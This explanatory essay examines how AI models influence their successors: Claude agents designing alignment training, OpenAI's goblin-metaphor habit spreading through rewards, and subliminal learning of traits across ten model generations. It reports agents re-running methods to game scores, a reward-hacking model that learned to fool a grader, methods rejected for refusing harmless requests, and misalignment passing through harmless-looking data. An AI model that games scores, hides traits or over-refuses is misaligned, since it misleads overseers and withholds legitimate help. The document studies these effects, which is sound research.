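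| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | A different regulation, the GDPR |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

Each run began with four agents searching the literature and writing a shared survey of known methods, detailed enough for someone to reproduce them. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel. Each agent read the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up its favourite as a short paper without results. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, checked the code against the rules. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result and posted it for the other agents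 to see. The agent then started again in a fresh session, with a memory file of what it had tried. A run lasted up to 48 hours, or until scores stopped rising.

Writing the paper first meant that no agent could invent a rationale afterwards. It also left an unusually good training record, with a stated reason for every method. (A stated reason need not be the real one, of course.)

### How the score works

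For each benchmark *b*, the score is the fraction of the possible improvement that training achieved:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

On each benchmark, training closes some fraction of the gap between the model's initial score and a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. Suppose a model starts at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 on three sycophancy tests and finishes at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. It has closed 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 of the first gap, 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 of the second and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 of the third. The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.37, compared with 0.43 for an ordinary average. If the third score had stayed at 0.2, the geometric mean would be zero and the ordinary average would be 0.35.

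This strictness is meant to catch methods that raise a benchmark score without fixing the underlying failure. For example, when one team of agents worked against a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others the team had not worked on.

The results carried over much better when the score included several benchmarks. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains also held when the researchers applied their selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models did better in almost every comparison using Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents a scenario, plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour, while a judge model rates the conversation.

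The claim that training preserved the models' other abilities is weaker. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected any method whose score for general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions fell below the original model's by more than sampling error could readily explain. With a few hundred questions per test, that rule catches only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of those drops could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why all ten scores fell.

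### Claude against 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea to specify a training method under the same rules as Claude. The researchers then implemented the method and trained the model three times. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and its search took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the best human idea.

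The contest was unfair to the humans, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. The humans submitted plans and never saw the results, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Taking the maximum of 150 noisy scores inflates the winning score even if all the methods are equally good. The geometric mean added to the humans' disadvantage, because a plan that fixed two benchmarks and left the third flat scored zero, and its author could not see this and adjust. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero.

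The headline figures for deception are also not directly comparable. In its summary of the study, Anthropic compares 85% of the gap closed by Claude with 20% closed by people. The 85% is an average of Claude's best results in several runs, while the 20% is the average for six people's proposals. Chen, Wen and Kirchner read the comparison as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose what to measure, Claude searches for promising methods and people refine them. Cost favours that arrangement, since an agent costs about $4 an hour to run and the human researchers received $150.

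### Sonnet 5 and the early Opus 4.8

In these experiments, a strong model trained much weaker ones. Developers who hope to have AI align its own successors need a weaker model to train a stronger one, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner also had Claude Sonnet 5 design alignment training for an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The difference in strength was small, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and the checkpoint 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The checkpoint had already received some supervised training on alignment-relevant data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

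An earlier result gave reason to doubt that this would work. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model under a weak teacher. On small open models, their best method closed 97% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do. When Anthropic's researchers tried the same method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, it made no statistically significant difference. The researchers suspected that the copies had exploited quirks of the models and datasets they were given.

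This time the agent worked directly on the production-grade model. It had to address all ten failures at once, and its score came from Petri audits instead of public benchmarks. To limit the resources each attempt needed, the researchers let Sonnet 5 create training data but not change the training method. They rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model more aware of being tested, or made it refuse more harmless requests.

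The check on refusals matters a great deal, judging by a companion experiment in which twelve Opus 4.8 agents spent a week on an open model with 32 billion weights. The score was the share of ten safety measures that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of the percentage of the gap closed on those measures. Closing 40% of the gap on five of the ten would score 0.5 × 40 = 20, the same as closing 20% on all ten. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0 but failed because it refused too many harmless requests, and every method that scored between the two failed for the same reason.

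In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. Training on it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Anthropic calls the best solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. If that figure refers to the number of examples, the production procedure uses more than 30 million.

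The difference is only seven points, but the comparison makes Sonnet 5 look better than it should. Petri was an independent test in the experiments on small models, because nobody had used it to choose the methods. Here it was the target, and the 65% is the best result from more than 50 attempts. Anthropic's production training presumably had to serve many purposes that this audit doesn't cover. The early supervised training also accounts for some of the result, because 2,400 examples may have a large effect on a model that has already learned most of what they demonstrate.

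Sonnet 5 produced an experimental version of Opus 4.8, while the public version received Anthropic's own training. A model did design a successor's alignment training here, but the result is not yet a widely used model whose behaviour has to be explained by an earlier model's choices.

A review of about 1,600 transcripts from the work on small models found attempts to cheat in 39. Most of these attempts were re-runs of the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

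### What the ban on distillation leaves open

Chen, Wen and Kirchner forbade the agents to train on text distilled from themselves or any other frontier model, or to use any larger model to generate data. They wanted to be able to tell whether the training method itself had caused any improvement. Without the rule, the quickest way to fix a sycophantic small model would be to have Opus 4.8 write a few thousand candid answers and train on those. The small model would improve, but by imitating Opus 4.8, and it might also pick up that model's phrasing and faults.

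The ban limits how Claude's traits could pass to the trained model through data, the most obvious route, but not through Claude's design choices. Claude still chose the training objective, the datasets, the filters, the settings and the situations in which the small model practised. The answers mostly came from other sources. About 74% of the methods used text that the small model itself had generated, so the untrained model was the main source of any traits passed on through data.

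Some of the designer's words still got into the training data despite the ban. Claude's winning method for deception planted a false statement in a prompt and trained the small model to open its reply with a fixed correction of three to five words, which the agent chose, followed by the model's own answer. If the trained model began to correct everyone with those same words, the explanation would be the data route from Opus 4.8.

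Public datasets are a larger gap, and 88% of the methods used one. Athanor had a similar ban on calling outside teachers, but Zhou and colleagues point out that much of the public data the agents trained on had been distilled from stronger models by its publishers. A rule against distilling from the designer doesn't keep out text from other, older models that is already in circulation.

Claude's biases could also affect the results through judging. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in the Petri audits of the small models, and language models graded some of the benchmarks. If a Claude judge favors a certain kind of hedged, polite answer, methods that produce such answers will rank higher on the leaderboard, and a Claude designer with the same bias would not notice the problem.

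### What the designer's habits explain

The training methods available to the designer can make a large difference to how much a trait improves. For sycophancy, Chen, Wen and Kirchner repeated the search with some of the designer's choices removed. Agents restricted to ordinary supervised fine-tuning closed at most 4.5% of the gap when they could build their own data, and 6.0% when they had to use unmodified public data. Allowing one more training objective, self-distillation, raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions on method, the agents reached 26.4%.

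In the winning recipe, the agent first found a direction in the small model's internal activity that went with sycophantic answers, and pushed the activity the opposite way while the model was running. It then used this adjusted model as a teacher, training the ordinary model to match the teacher's word probabilities without the push. Whoever chooses between this method and plain fine-tuning has a real influence on how sycophantic the resulting model is. However, each figure comes from one search on one small model, and Sonnet 5 did well on the early Opus 4.8 while controlling only the data.

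Claude's choices were very similar across runs. In the sycophancy runs, 98% of the proposed methods used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Once the training record is known, knowing the designer adds nothing to a prediction of the successor's behaviour, and the same is true of any ancestor. But a flaw is inherited if the successor would have lacked it, or had less of it, had an ancestor been different. Whether a side effect of the technique used in the sycophancy runs counts as inherited from Opus 4.8 therefore depends on what another designer would have chosen.

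There is a fair amount of evidence that another designer would have chosen much the same. Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute the uniformity to the dominant literature on each failure, which any designer would read. For deception, the best human idea and Claude's best method shared a core mechanism, training the model under pressure to give the answer it gives without pressure. People were no more original than Claude, either. Judge models rated the novelty of its winning methods at 39 out of 100 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, and of the human ideas at 36 and 41. (The judges were Claude models too.)

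The score also influenced which methods the agents tried. For jailbreaks and for concealing uncertainty, they switched from fine-tuning to preference optimisation about halfway through, once preference optimisation was scoring better. The tendency to refuse harmless requests in the week-long runs seems to come from the audit, which rewards refusals, so any designer, human or AI, would probably run into it.

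The agents could score well with more than one technique. Without a novelty requirement, Claude chose a conventional method. When the researchers accepted only methods that a judge considered surprising, the winning methods' novelty rose to 64 and 66, and their scores matched or beat those of the ordinary runs. The choice of method also affected how the trained model behaved. In the Petri audits, the model trained with the more novel method was far safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

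Giving Claude different starting points increased the variety of its methods only briefly. In one experiment on jailbreaks, some teams began with five different human ideas and others with one shared idea. Variety was measured in bits, with 3 meaning equal use of eight families of methods. It started at 1.9 for the first group and 1.5 for the second, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and both groups later settled near 0.4. Claude may have returned to its habits, or every team may have found the same best answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because Claude ran the search in every team.

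In the April study, Anthropic found that Claude agents without assigned starting points also quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. The four Claude agents in Athanor all built on the same public collection of reasoning examples within an hour. They were good at spotting data with the wrong format, length or difficulty, but Zhou and colleagues found that they rarely checked whether the answers were correct. A designer could plausibly cause a flaw this way. If the collection contained wrong answers, the new model would learn them, and three more copies of the same designer would be unlikely to notice.

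In the August study, every designer and monitor was a Claude model, so the study can show that Claude's methods reduced sycophancy, but not that the models turned out differently because Claude designed their training. To measure how much the choice of designer mattered, researchers would have to give the same task and rules to another company's model, or to people who could iterate, and compare the traits of the resulting models.

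PostTrainBench does vary the designer, although it measures ability rather than character, and its scores suggest how noisy such a comparison can be. On the function-calling test, models trained by Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 18 points between repeated runs, while models trained by GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8%, with a standard deviation of about 51 points. That spread makes the 45-point gap weaker evidence of a difference between the designers. The agent program also affects scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged about 20% over the whole benchmark with OpenAI's own program and 7.7% with an open-source one. A few runs per designer were enough for Rank and colleagues to rank the agents overall, but tracing a subtle trait to one of them would take many more.

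Neither the work on small models nor the Opus 4.8 run tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Commercial models routinely get such training, and it might undo what the model learned from 2,400 examples. Sonnet 5's work would then remain in the training record but explain little about the finished model. The intended effect might also fade while a side effect of the method survives, which would be harder for developers because the purpose of the training that produced it would no longer be visible in the model.

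## How goblin metaphors spread through OpenAI's models

During 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, so that they might call a software bug a gremlin. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit began as a side effect of a reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, then entered the training examples for a later model and persisted after the original training ended. Some steps in this explanation have much better evidence than others.

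### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so outsiders can't tell how common either word was. The company did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

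*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, defines a tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the text needs at that point, so a common word isn't necessarily a tic. OpenAI later made much the same distinction. It also counted "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin.

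As a stopgap, OpenAI told Codex never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. Users found the instruction in late April, and OpenAI published its explanation within days.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written just before OpenAI's explanation, offers some outside evidence for the rise. It quotes Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, which saw the same trend across GPT models in its own traffic, where no instruction suppressed the words. The post also describes a failed attempt to reproduce the habit. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and it mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The post took this as evidence against reward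 training as the cause.

Ten answers are too few to rule out a habit like this. If one answer in a hundred contains a goblin, a sample of ten will contain none about 90% of the time. The questions were also about creatures, but the habit was to bring them up when the subject was something else.

### What the reward audit found

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. Part of the difference probably came from the personality's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. It told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also bring up goblins more often.

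OpenAI cited the concentration as evidence against a broad internet trend, which it would have expected to spread more evenly. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, andreea considers this argument reasonable but not enough, because the model could still have learned the words from internet culture and used them when given a playful prompt. To find out whether training had strengthened the habit, OpenAI had to look at the rewards.

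The team used Codex to compare reinforcement learning answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

This is good evidence that training reinforced the habit under the Nerdy prompt. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that the tasks that suited goblins also happened to earn high scores. The percentage doesn't measure the size of the preference, since a dataset with a tiny difference counts as much as one with a large difference. It also doesn't show that the word itself earned the extra reward, because answers with goblins may have been more playful in general. OpenAI could check this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same answers and scoring them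 again, without training anything.

Reinforcement learning makes the whole rewarded answer more likely, including any goblins in it, whether the reward favoured the goblins themselves or only the playful tone. The repair depends on which it was, though. If the reward favoured playfulness, it could still strengthen some other playful tic after a filter for creature words was added.

Codex runs on OpenAI's own models, so it was helping to investigate models related to its own. A model with the same habit might not notice anything odd, but here people had already picked the words to look for. Anyone with the stored answers and scores could check the comparison with a simple script. Deciding that mentions of frogs were legitimate and mentions of pigeons were not takes more judgement, and a model that likes creature metaphors might accept too many of them. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or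 a model did that sorting.

The investigation led OpenAI to change the rewards and the training data. If a later model uses fewer goblin metaphors as a result, Codex is part of the explanation.

### Why goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins also became more common without it. To see whether the habit was transferring, OpenAI tracked these mentions during training in samples with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt had gone from 2% of samples to 6%, the rate without it might have gone from 0.02% to about 0.06%.

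OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from Nerdy training to everything else, but the evidence for this is correlational. Both rates could also have risen without any transfer if another reward in the same run favoured whimsical answers under every prompt.

*YouTube Summaries* (2026), a digest of a programmer's video about the case, gives increases of 3,881% for the Nerdy personality and 737% for another called Quirky. The habit could have spread from Nerdy to Quirky, or a separate reward for quirkiness could have had the same bias.

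OpenAI reports no direct test of the transfer. Such a test would repeat the training run from the same starting weights with the Nerdy reward switched off. If goblins still became more common in samples without the Nerdy prompt, the reward could not be the main reason for the increase.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments with goblins, using small open models and supervised fine-tuning instead of rewards. They had a model write thousands of answers that all mentioned a goblin, then trained models on those answers under various system prompts. When models were trained under "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. One such model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited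 to that prompt, where the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

That counts against the simplest version of OpenAI's explanation, that training under the Nerdy prompt is enough by itself. But GPT-5.4 may have already tended to mention goblins before this training, since they had become more common with GPT-5.1. Zhao and colleagues tested something similar by giving a model goblin training with no system prompt, then more under a specific one. The table shows how often goblins appeared, averaged over three specific prompts.

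| Goblin training | Answers under the specific prompt | Answers under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training a fresh model under the specific prompt had almost no effect on its behavior under other prompts. In a model that already had the habit, the same training coincided with a rise in the habit under other prompts, from 46.4% to 68.0%. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, a mild habit from an earlier stage could help explain why the Nerdy reward had such wide effects.

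Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona, the character a model adopts without special instructions, which also influences how it behaves in other roles. They measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal activity from its default state. Habits learned under prompts that moved it further tended to spread less. Across 15 prompts and four behaviours, the correlation between distance and confinement averaged 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

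They also looked for the mechanism by replacing some of a trained model's internal activity with that of the untrained model. When the goblin habit was confined to one prompt, it depended mainly on activity at the system prompt. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, it depended more on activity at the marker that opens every reply. OpenAI gives no comparable explanation of the mechanism in GPT-5.5.

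Fine-tuning on finished examples may not spread a habit the same way rewards do. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming tasks, with a grader that the model could fool. Every training task used the same system prompt, which described the model as an expert Python programmer. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of answers with that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% with a prompt that prohibited cheating. Rewarded behaviour can therefore spread well beyond its original prompt, although a programmer prompt may be closer to the model's default than a nerdy mentor prompt is.

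Developers may be able to prevent some of this spread. After goblin training under the helpful-assistant prompt, goblins appeared in 39.4% of the model's answers under other prompts. That fell to 4.5% when Zhao and colleagues penalised changes to the answers the model gives with no system prompt. The model still used goblins under the training prompt. OpenAI could try the same penalty when it trains another personality.

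### How the habit could have reached GPT-5.5

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could carry the habit from reinforcement learning into later fine-tuning. Its evidence differs from step to step.

| Step in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Playful style earns a reward | The purpose of the Nerdy reward |
| Some of the rewarded answers contain creature words | Higher scores for such answers in 76.2% of datasets |
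| The model produces those words more often during training | Mention rates tracked over the run |
| Developers use model-written answers for supervised fine-tuning | Many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's data |
| The model becomes readier to use the words | More mentions in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4 |

The evidence is weakest for the last two steps. OpenAI found the words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples, but it doesn't say how many examples contained them or how many of those came from answers that had earned the Nerdy reward, so some may have had other origins. Training on goblin metaphors would be expected to encourage them, but finding them in the data doesn't show how much of GPT-5.5's habit they caused.

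Retiring Nerdy removed a prompt that had produced two thirds of the goblin mentions in ChatGPT, but this was not enough because it did not change any weights or training examples. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so its training could include the examples full of creatures.

The Nerdy reward may also still have been in use for part of GPT-5.5's training. OpenAI says it removed the reward but doesn't say exactly when. If the reward produced the habit in GPT-5.5 directly, the habit had the same cause in both models, and GPT-5.5 need not have inherited it from its predecessor. If the examples produced the habit, and an earlier model wrote them, GPT-5.5 inherited it through its training data.

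OpenAI could separate these possibilities with four training runs: one with both the Nerdy reward and the creature-word examples, one with only the examples, one with only the reward, and one with neither. To keep the amount of data equal, it could rewrite the examples with ordinary metaphors instead of deleting them. If goblins became rarer only when the examples changed, that would suggest inheritance.

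The fourth run is necessary because either cause might be enough alone. Removing just the reward, or just the examples, might make little difference, and someone who tried only those two runs could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Repeating all four at full scale would be very expensive, so a sensible first attempt would use smaller models and several random seeds. The results might not apply to GPT-5.5, but they would at least show whether the proposed loop can work.

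For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words. Making both changes at once was a reasonable fix, but even if the goblin metaphors disappeared completely, OpenAI could not tell from that which change had worked. A word filter can also miss some preferences, because models can pass them on through data that contains no visible trace of them.

OpenAI appears to have published no figures since then on whether the fix lasted, though it has released several newer models, including those described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. A convincing check would count creature words in ordinary conversations with models that haven't been instructed to avoid them. Outsiders could at least run that check on GPT-5.5, because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction.

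### Why the explanation stops at the reward

OpenAI traced the habit to the Nerdy reward but did not explain why that reward favoured creatures. It didn't need to know why to make the repair, because if the reward caused the habit, removing it should stop further reinforcement whatever the reason for the scores. Once the scores are in the training record, knowing who or what produced them also adds nothing to the explanation of how the model learned the habit.

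Before OpenAI published its account, the writer Scott Alexander, quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, suspected that a couple of human raters liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their feedback. OpenAI's explanation supports the part about training, but the company doesn't say whether the scores came from people, from a network trained to imitate human ratings, or from a language model applying written criteria.

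If the raters were people who simply liked goblins, the explanation is human taste, which lies outside the lineage of models. If a language model gave the scores, that model is an ancestor through its role as judge, and its own training is the next place to look. It might have associated nerdiness with goblins because programmers do. One reader of the post quoted an early Unix manual in which a gnome deep in the system collects whatever the user types. A judge trained on such writing could have rewarded goblins because it was following its instructions, without favoring goblins themselves.

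OpenAI has a method that could help to describe the preference. On its alignment blog, OpenAI presents Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), which trains a model to write grading criteria, called a rubric, in plain language. A separate language model then uses the rubric to choose between pairs of answers. ARGO looks for the rubric that makes this judge agree as closely as possible with a trained reward model, by minimising the average of

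KL( rm(y₁ > y₂ | x), llm(y₁ > y₂ | x, rubric) )

Here x is a prompt, and y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it. The first term is the probability that the reward model ranks y₁ above y₂, and the second is the same probability for the judge. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance between probabilities also used in DiscoRL's update.

Suppose the reward model assigns a probability of 0.8 that an answer with a goblin is better than an equally playful one without. If the rubric's only criterion is playfulness, the judge might assign 0.5, a divergence of about 0.19 from the reward model. If the rubric also includes whimsical creatures as a criterion, the judge might assign 0.75, which reduces the divergence to about 0.007. If this held over many pairs, the second rubric would better describe what the reward model scores highly.

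ARGO would help only if the Nerdy reward came from a trained reward model. If it came from a language model applying written criteria, those criteria would already be the rubric, and the open question would be why the model applied them in a way that favored goblins. Even a good rubric wouldn't explain where the preference came from. To find that out, OpenAI would need the original ratings, or new reward models trained without the suspect raters or examples.

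That work would be excessive for a few goblin metaphors, but it could be worthwhile if the same raters or judge also produced rewards for other personalities. Those rewards might share the bias, or have other biases that nobody has noticed because they don't produce such a conspicuous word.

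## A preference passed through ten generations of models

A word search can find goblins in training data, but other traits can pass between models through data in which no reader would notice them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model only on lists of numbers, and it acquired a preference for owls from the model that had written the lists.

### Owls in lists of numbers

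Cloud and colleagues took a starting model and turned it into a teacher that preferred owls, either by telling it in its system prompt that it loved them or by fine-tuning it. The teacher then continued lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". The researchers discarded every answer that broke a strict number format and fine-tuned a student, a new copy of the starting model, on the rest. The student never saw the system prompt or the word "owl", but its preference for owls rose well above the starting model's, and above that of a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no special prompt.

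The same thing happened with preferences for other animals and for trees, and with misalignment. Misaligned teachers produced misaligned students, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Misalignment also passed through written-out reasoning on maths problems, even though the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Students of well-behaved teachers did not become misaligned.

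Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and found no sign of the traits. Language models prompted to look for them could not reliably detect them either. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, states that the teacher and student must have the same starting model or behaviourally matched ones. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. So the lists do not contain a hidden message about owls that any capable model could read.

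More likely, the instruction to love owls slightly changes all of the teacher's probabilities, including those for numbers. For example, the teacher might write 384 after a certain list 1.1% of the time instead of 1.0%. The student has to adjust its weights to match thousands of small differences like this one, and because it started from the same weights as the teacher, the adjustment can also give it the preference for owls.

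### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that makes part of this picture exact. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) outlines its core. The teacher and student start from the same weights, and learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount ΔT. The table J gives, for each output and each weight, how much the output changes per unit change in that weight. The teacher's outputs therefore change by about JΔT.

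The student now takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step changes its weights by

ΔS = α JᵀJ ΔT

where α is a positive number set by the learning rate, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To compare the two moves, multiply them weight by weight and add up the results, which gives their inner product:

ΔT · ΔS = α |JΔT|² ≥ 0

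A squared length is never negative, so the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and its only output is the first weight minus the second. Learning to like owls raises the teacher's weights by 3 and 1, so the output rises by 2. With α = 0.1, imitating that output changes the student's weights by +0.2 and −0.2. The student's second weight falls although the teacher's rose, but the inner product of the two models' weight changes is still positive, at 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the teacher's change had come from one small gradient step on owl text, a positive inner product would also mean that the student had become slightly better at predicting owl text.

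The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start with identical weights, that the teacher's weights change only slightly, and that the student takes a single small step of ordinary gradient descent. The change in the teacher's weights must also affect its outputs. If the teacher's two weights had each risen by 2, the output would have stayed the same and the student would have learned nothing. The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect or guarantee that the student keeps moving in the same direction over thousands of steps.

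The effect is easy to produce in small networks. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits and gave it some spare outputs that the task didn't use. A student with the same starting weights learned to match only the spare outputs, on inputs that contained no digits, and could then recognise digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the spare outputs change during the teacher's training only because they share hidden layers with the digit outputs.

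Zhang and Chen also varied how far the teacher moved. Students learned more from teachers that had moved further, but only up to a point. Beyond that they learned less, as expected when the small-move assumption fails. Zhang and Chen then ran the experiment without spare outputs. They trained networks on both digits and pictures of clothing, taught a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, and had the student imitate only the teacher's answers about digits. Students with a convolutional network, a standard design for images, did not pick up the confusion at all. Students with a narrow, simpler network made the mistake about 41% as often as their teachers, and wider versions made it less often. In a simulated quantum network, the figure was 95%. All the students had the teacher's starting weights, but the answers about digits carried different amounts of information about what the teacher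 had learned about clothing.

### An owl preference in three lineages

When a student becomes a teacher, the trait might fade, persist or grow. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed an owl preference through ten rounds of training. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights, and fine-tuned three copies on 90 answers that all named the owl. Each copy became the first teacher in its own lineage.

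Each teacher answered 30,000 requests to continue a short list of numbers with eight more. Vo and colleagues kept only the answers made of digits, spaces and a few punctuation marks, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on them. That copy then wrote the numbers used to train the next, and so on to the tenth generation. Every generation started from Qwen's original weights, so the numbers were all that one generation passed to the next.

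Vo and colleagues measured the preference in two ways, using 20 questions that ask for a choice of animal, such as which species a podcast should devote an episode to. The first measure was the number of answers that mentioned owls. Training on owl text shifts a teacher's internal activity away from the original Qwen's in a certain direction, and the second measure was how far a student's activity had shifted in the same direction. They scored each lineage along a direction taken from the other two teachers, so that its own teacher could not influence its score.

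| Generation | Answers that mention owls | Internal measure, as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | about 75% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 57.5% |

The original Qwen mentioned owls in none of 300 answers, so 21.1% is well above what chance would produce. Vo and colleagues also ran a control lineage for two generations without any owl training, and its internal measure stayed close to zero. They also checked whether a mention of owls expressed a preference. A person who did not know which model wrote each answer agreed with the word count on all 340 sampled answers, and a panel of seven language models agreed on 339.

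Most of the loss came at the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, the internal measure fell more and more slowly, along a curve that would leave it at 51% of the teacher's value in generation 30 and 45% in generation 100. Those two figures are long extrapolations from only ten data points, and the owl mentions are too noisy to show whether they would eventually stop or level off.

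The three lineages are not a fair sample. Vo and colleagues chose the first teacher's random seed in advance, but they picked the other two teachers because an unusually large share of their answers passed the filter. Eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds all mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. When asked for numbers, though, some gave almost nothing but numbers and others mostly wrote text, so the share that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The teacher at the bottom of that range left only 444 usable examples. Students trained on 444 examples from a more productive teacher mentioned owls in 3.9% of answers, compared with 36.7% for a student with that teacher's full set. (Both figures come from an older set of questions.)

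Strengthening a preference can even make it harder to pass on. In one variation, Vo and colleagues gave a teacher four times as much trainable capacity, and it put owls into 83% of its number lists. The filter removed most of those lists, and the student hardly mentioned owls at all. The experiment shows that a harmless preference can last for ten generations in one kind of model under favourable conditions. It provides little evidence about how often that would happen, or whether a weaker or more dangerous trait would last as long.

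### Students that never mention owls

Vo and colleagues trained every generation with Qwen's default system prompt, which names the model and calls it a helpful assistant. When they tested the tenth generation with an empty system prompt, none of its 180 answers mentioned owls, although the teachers still mentioned them in about 80% of answers under the same conditions. The students' internal measure was still positive on all 20 questions, at about 30% of its value with the default prompt.

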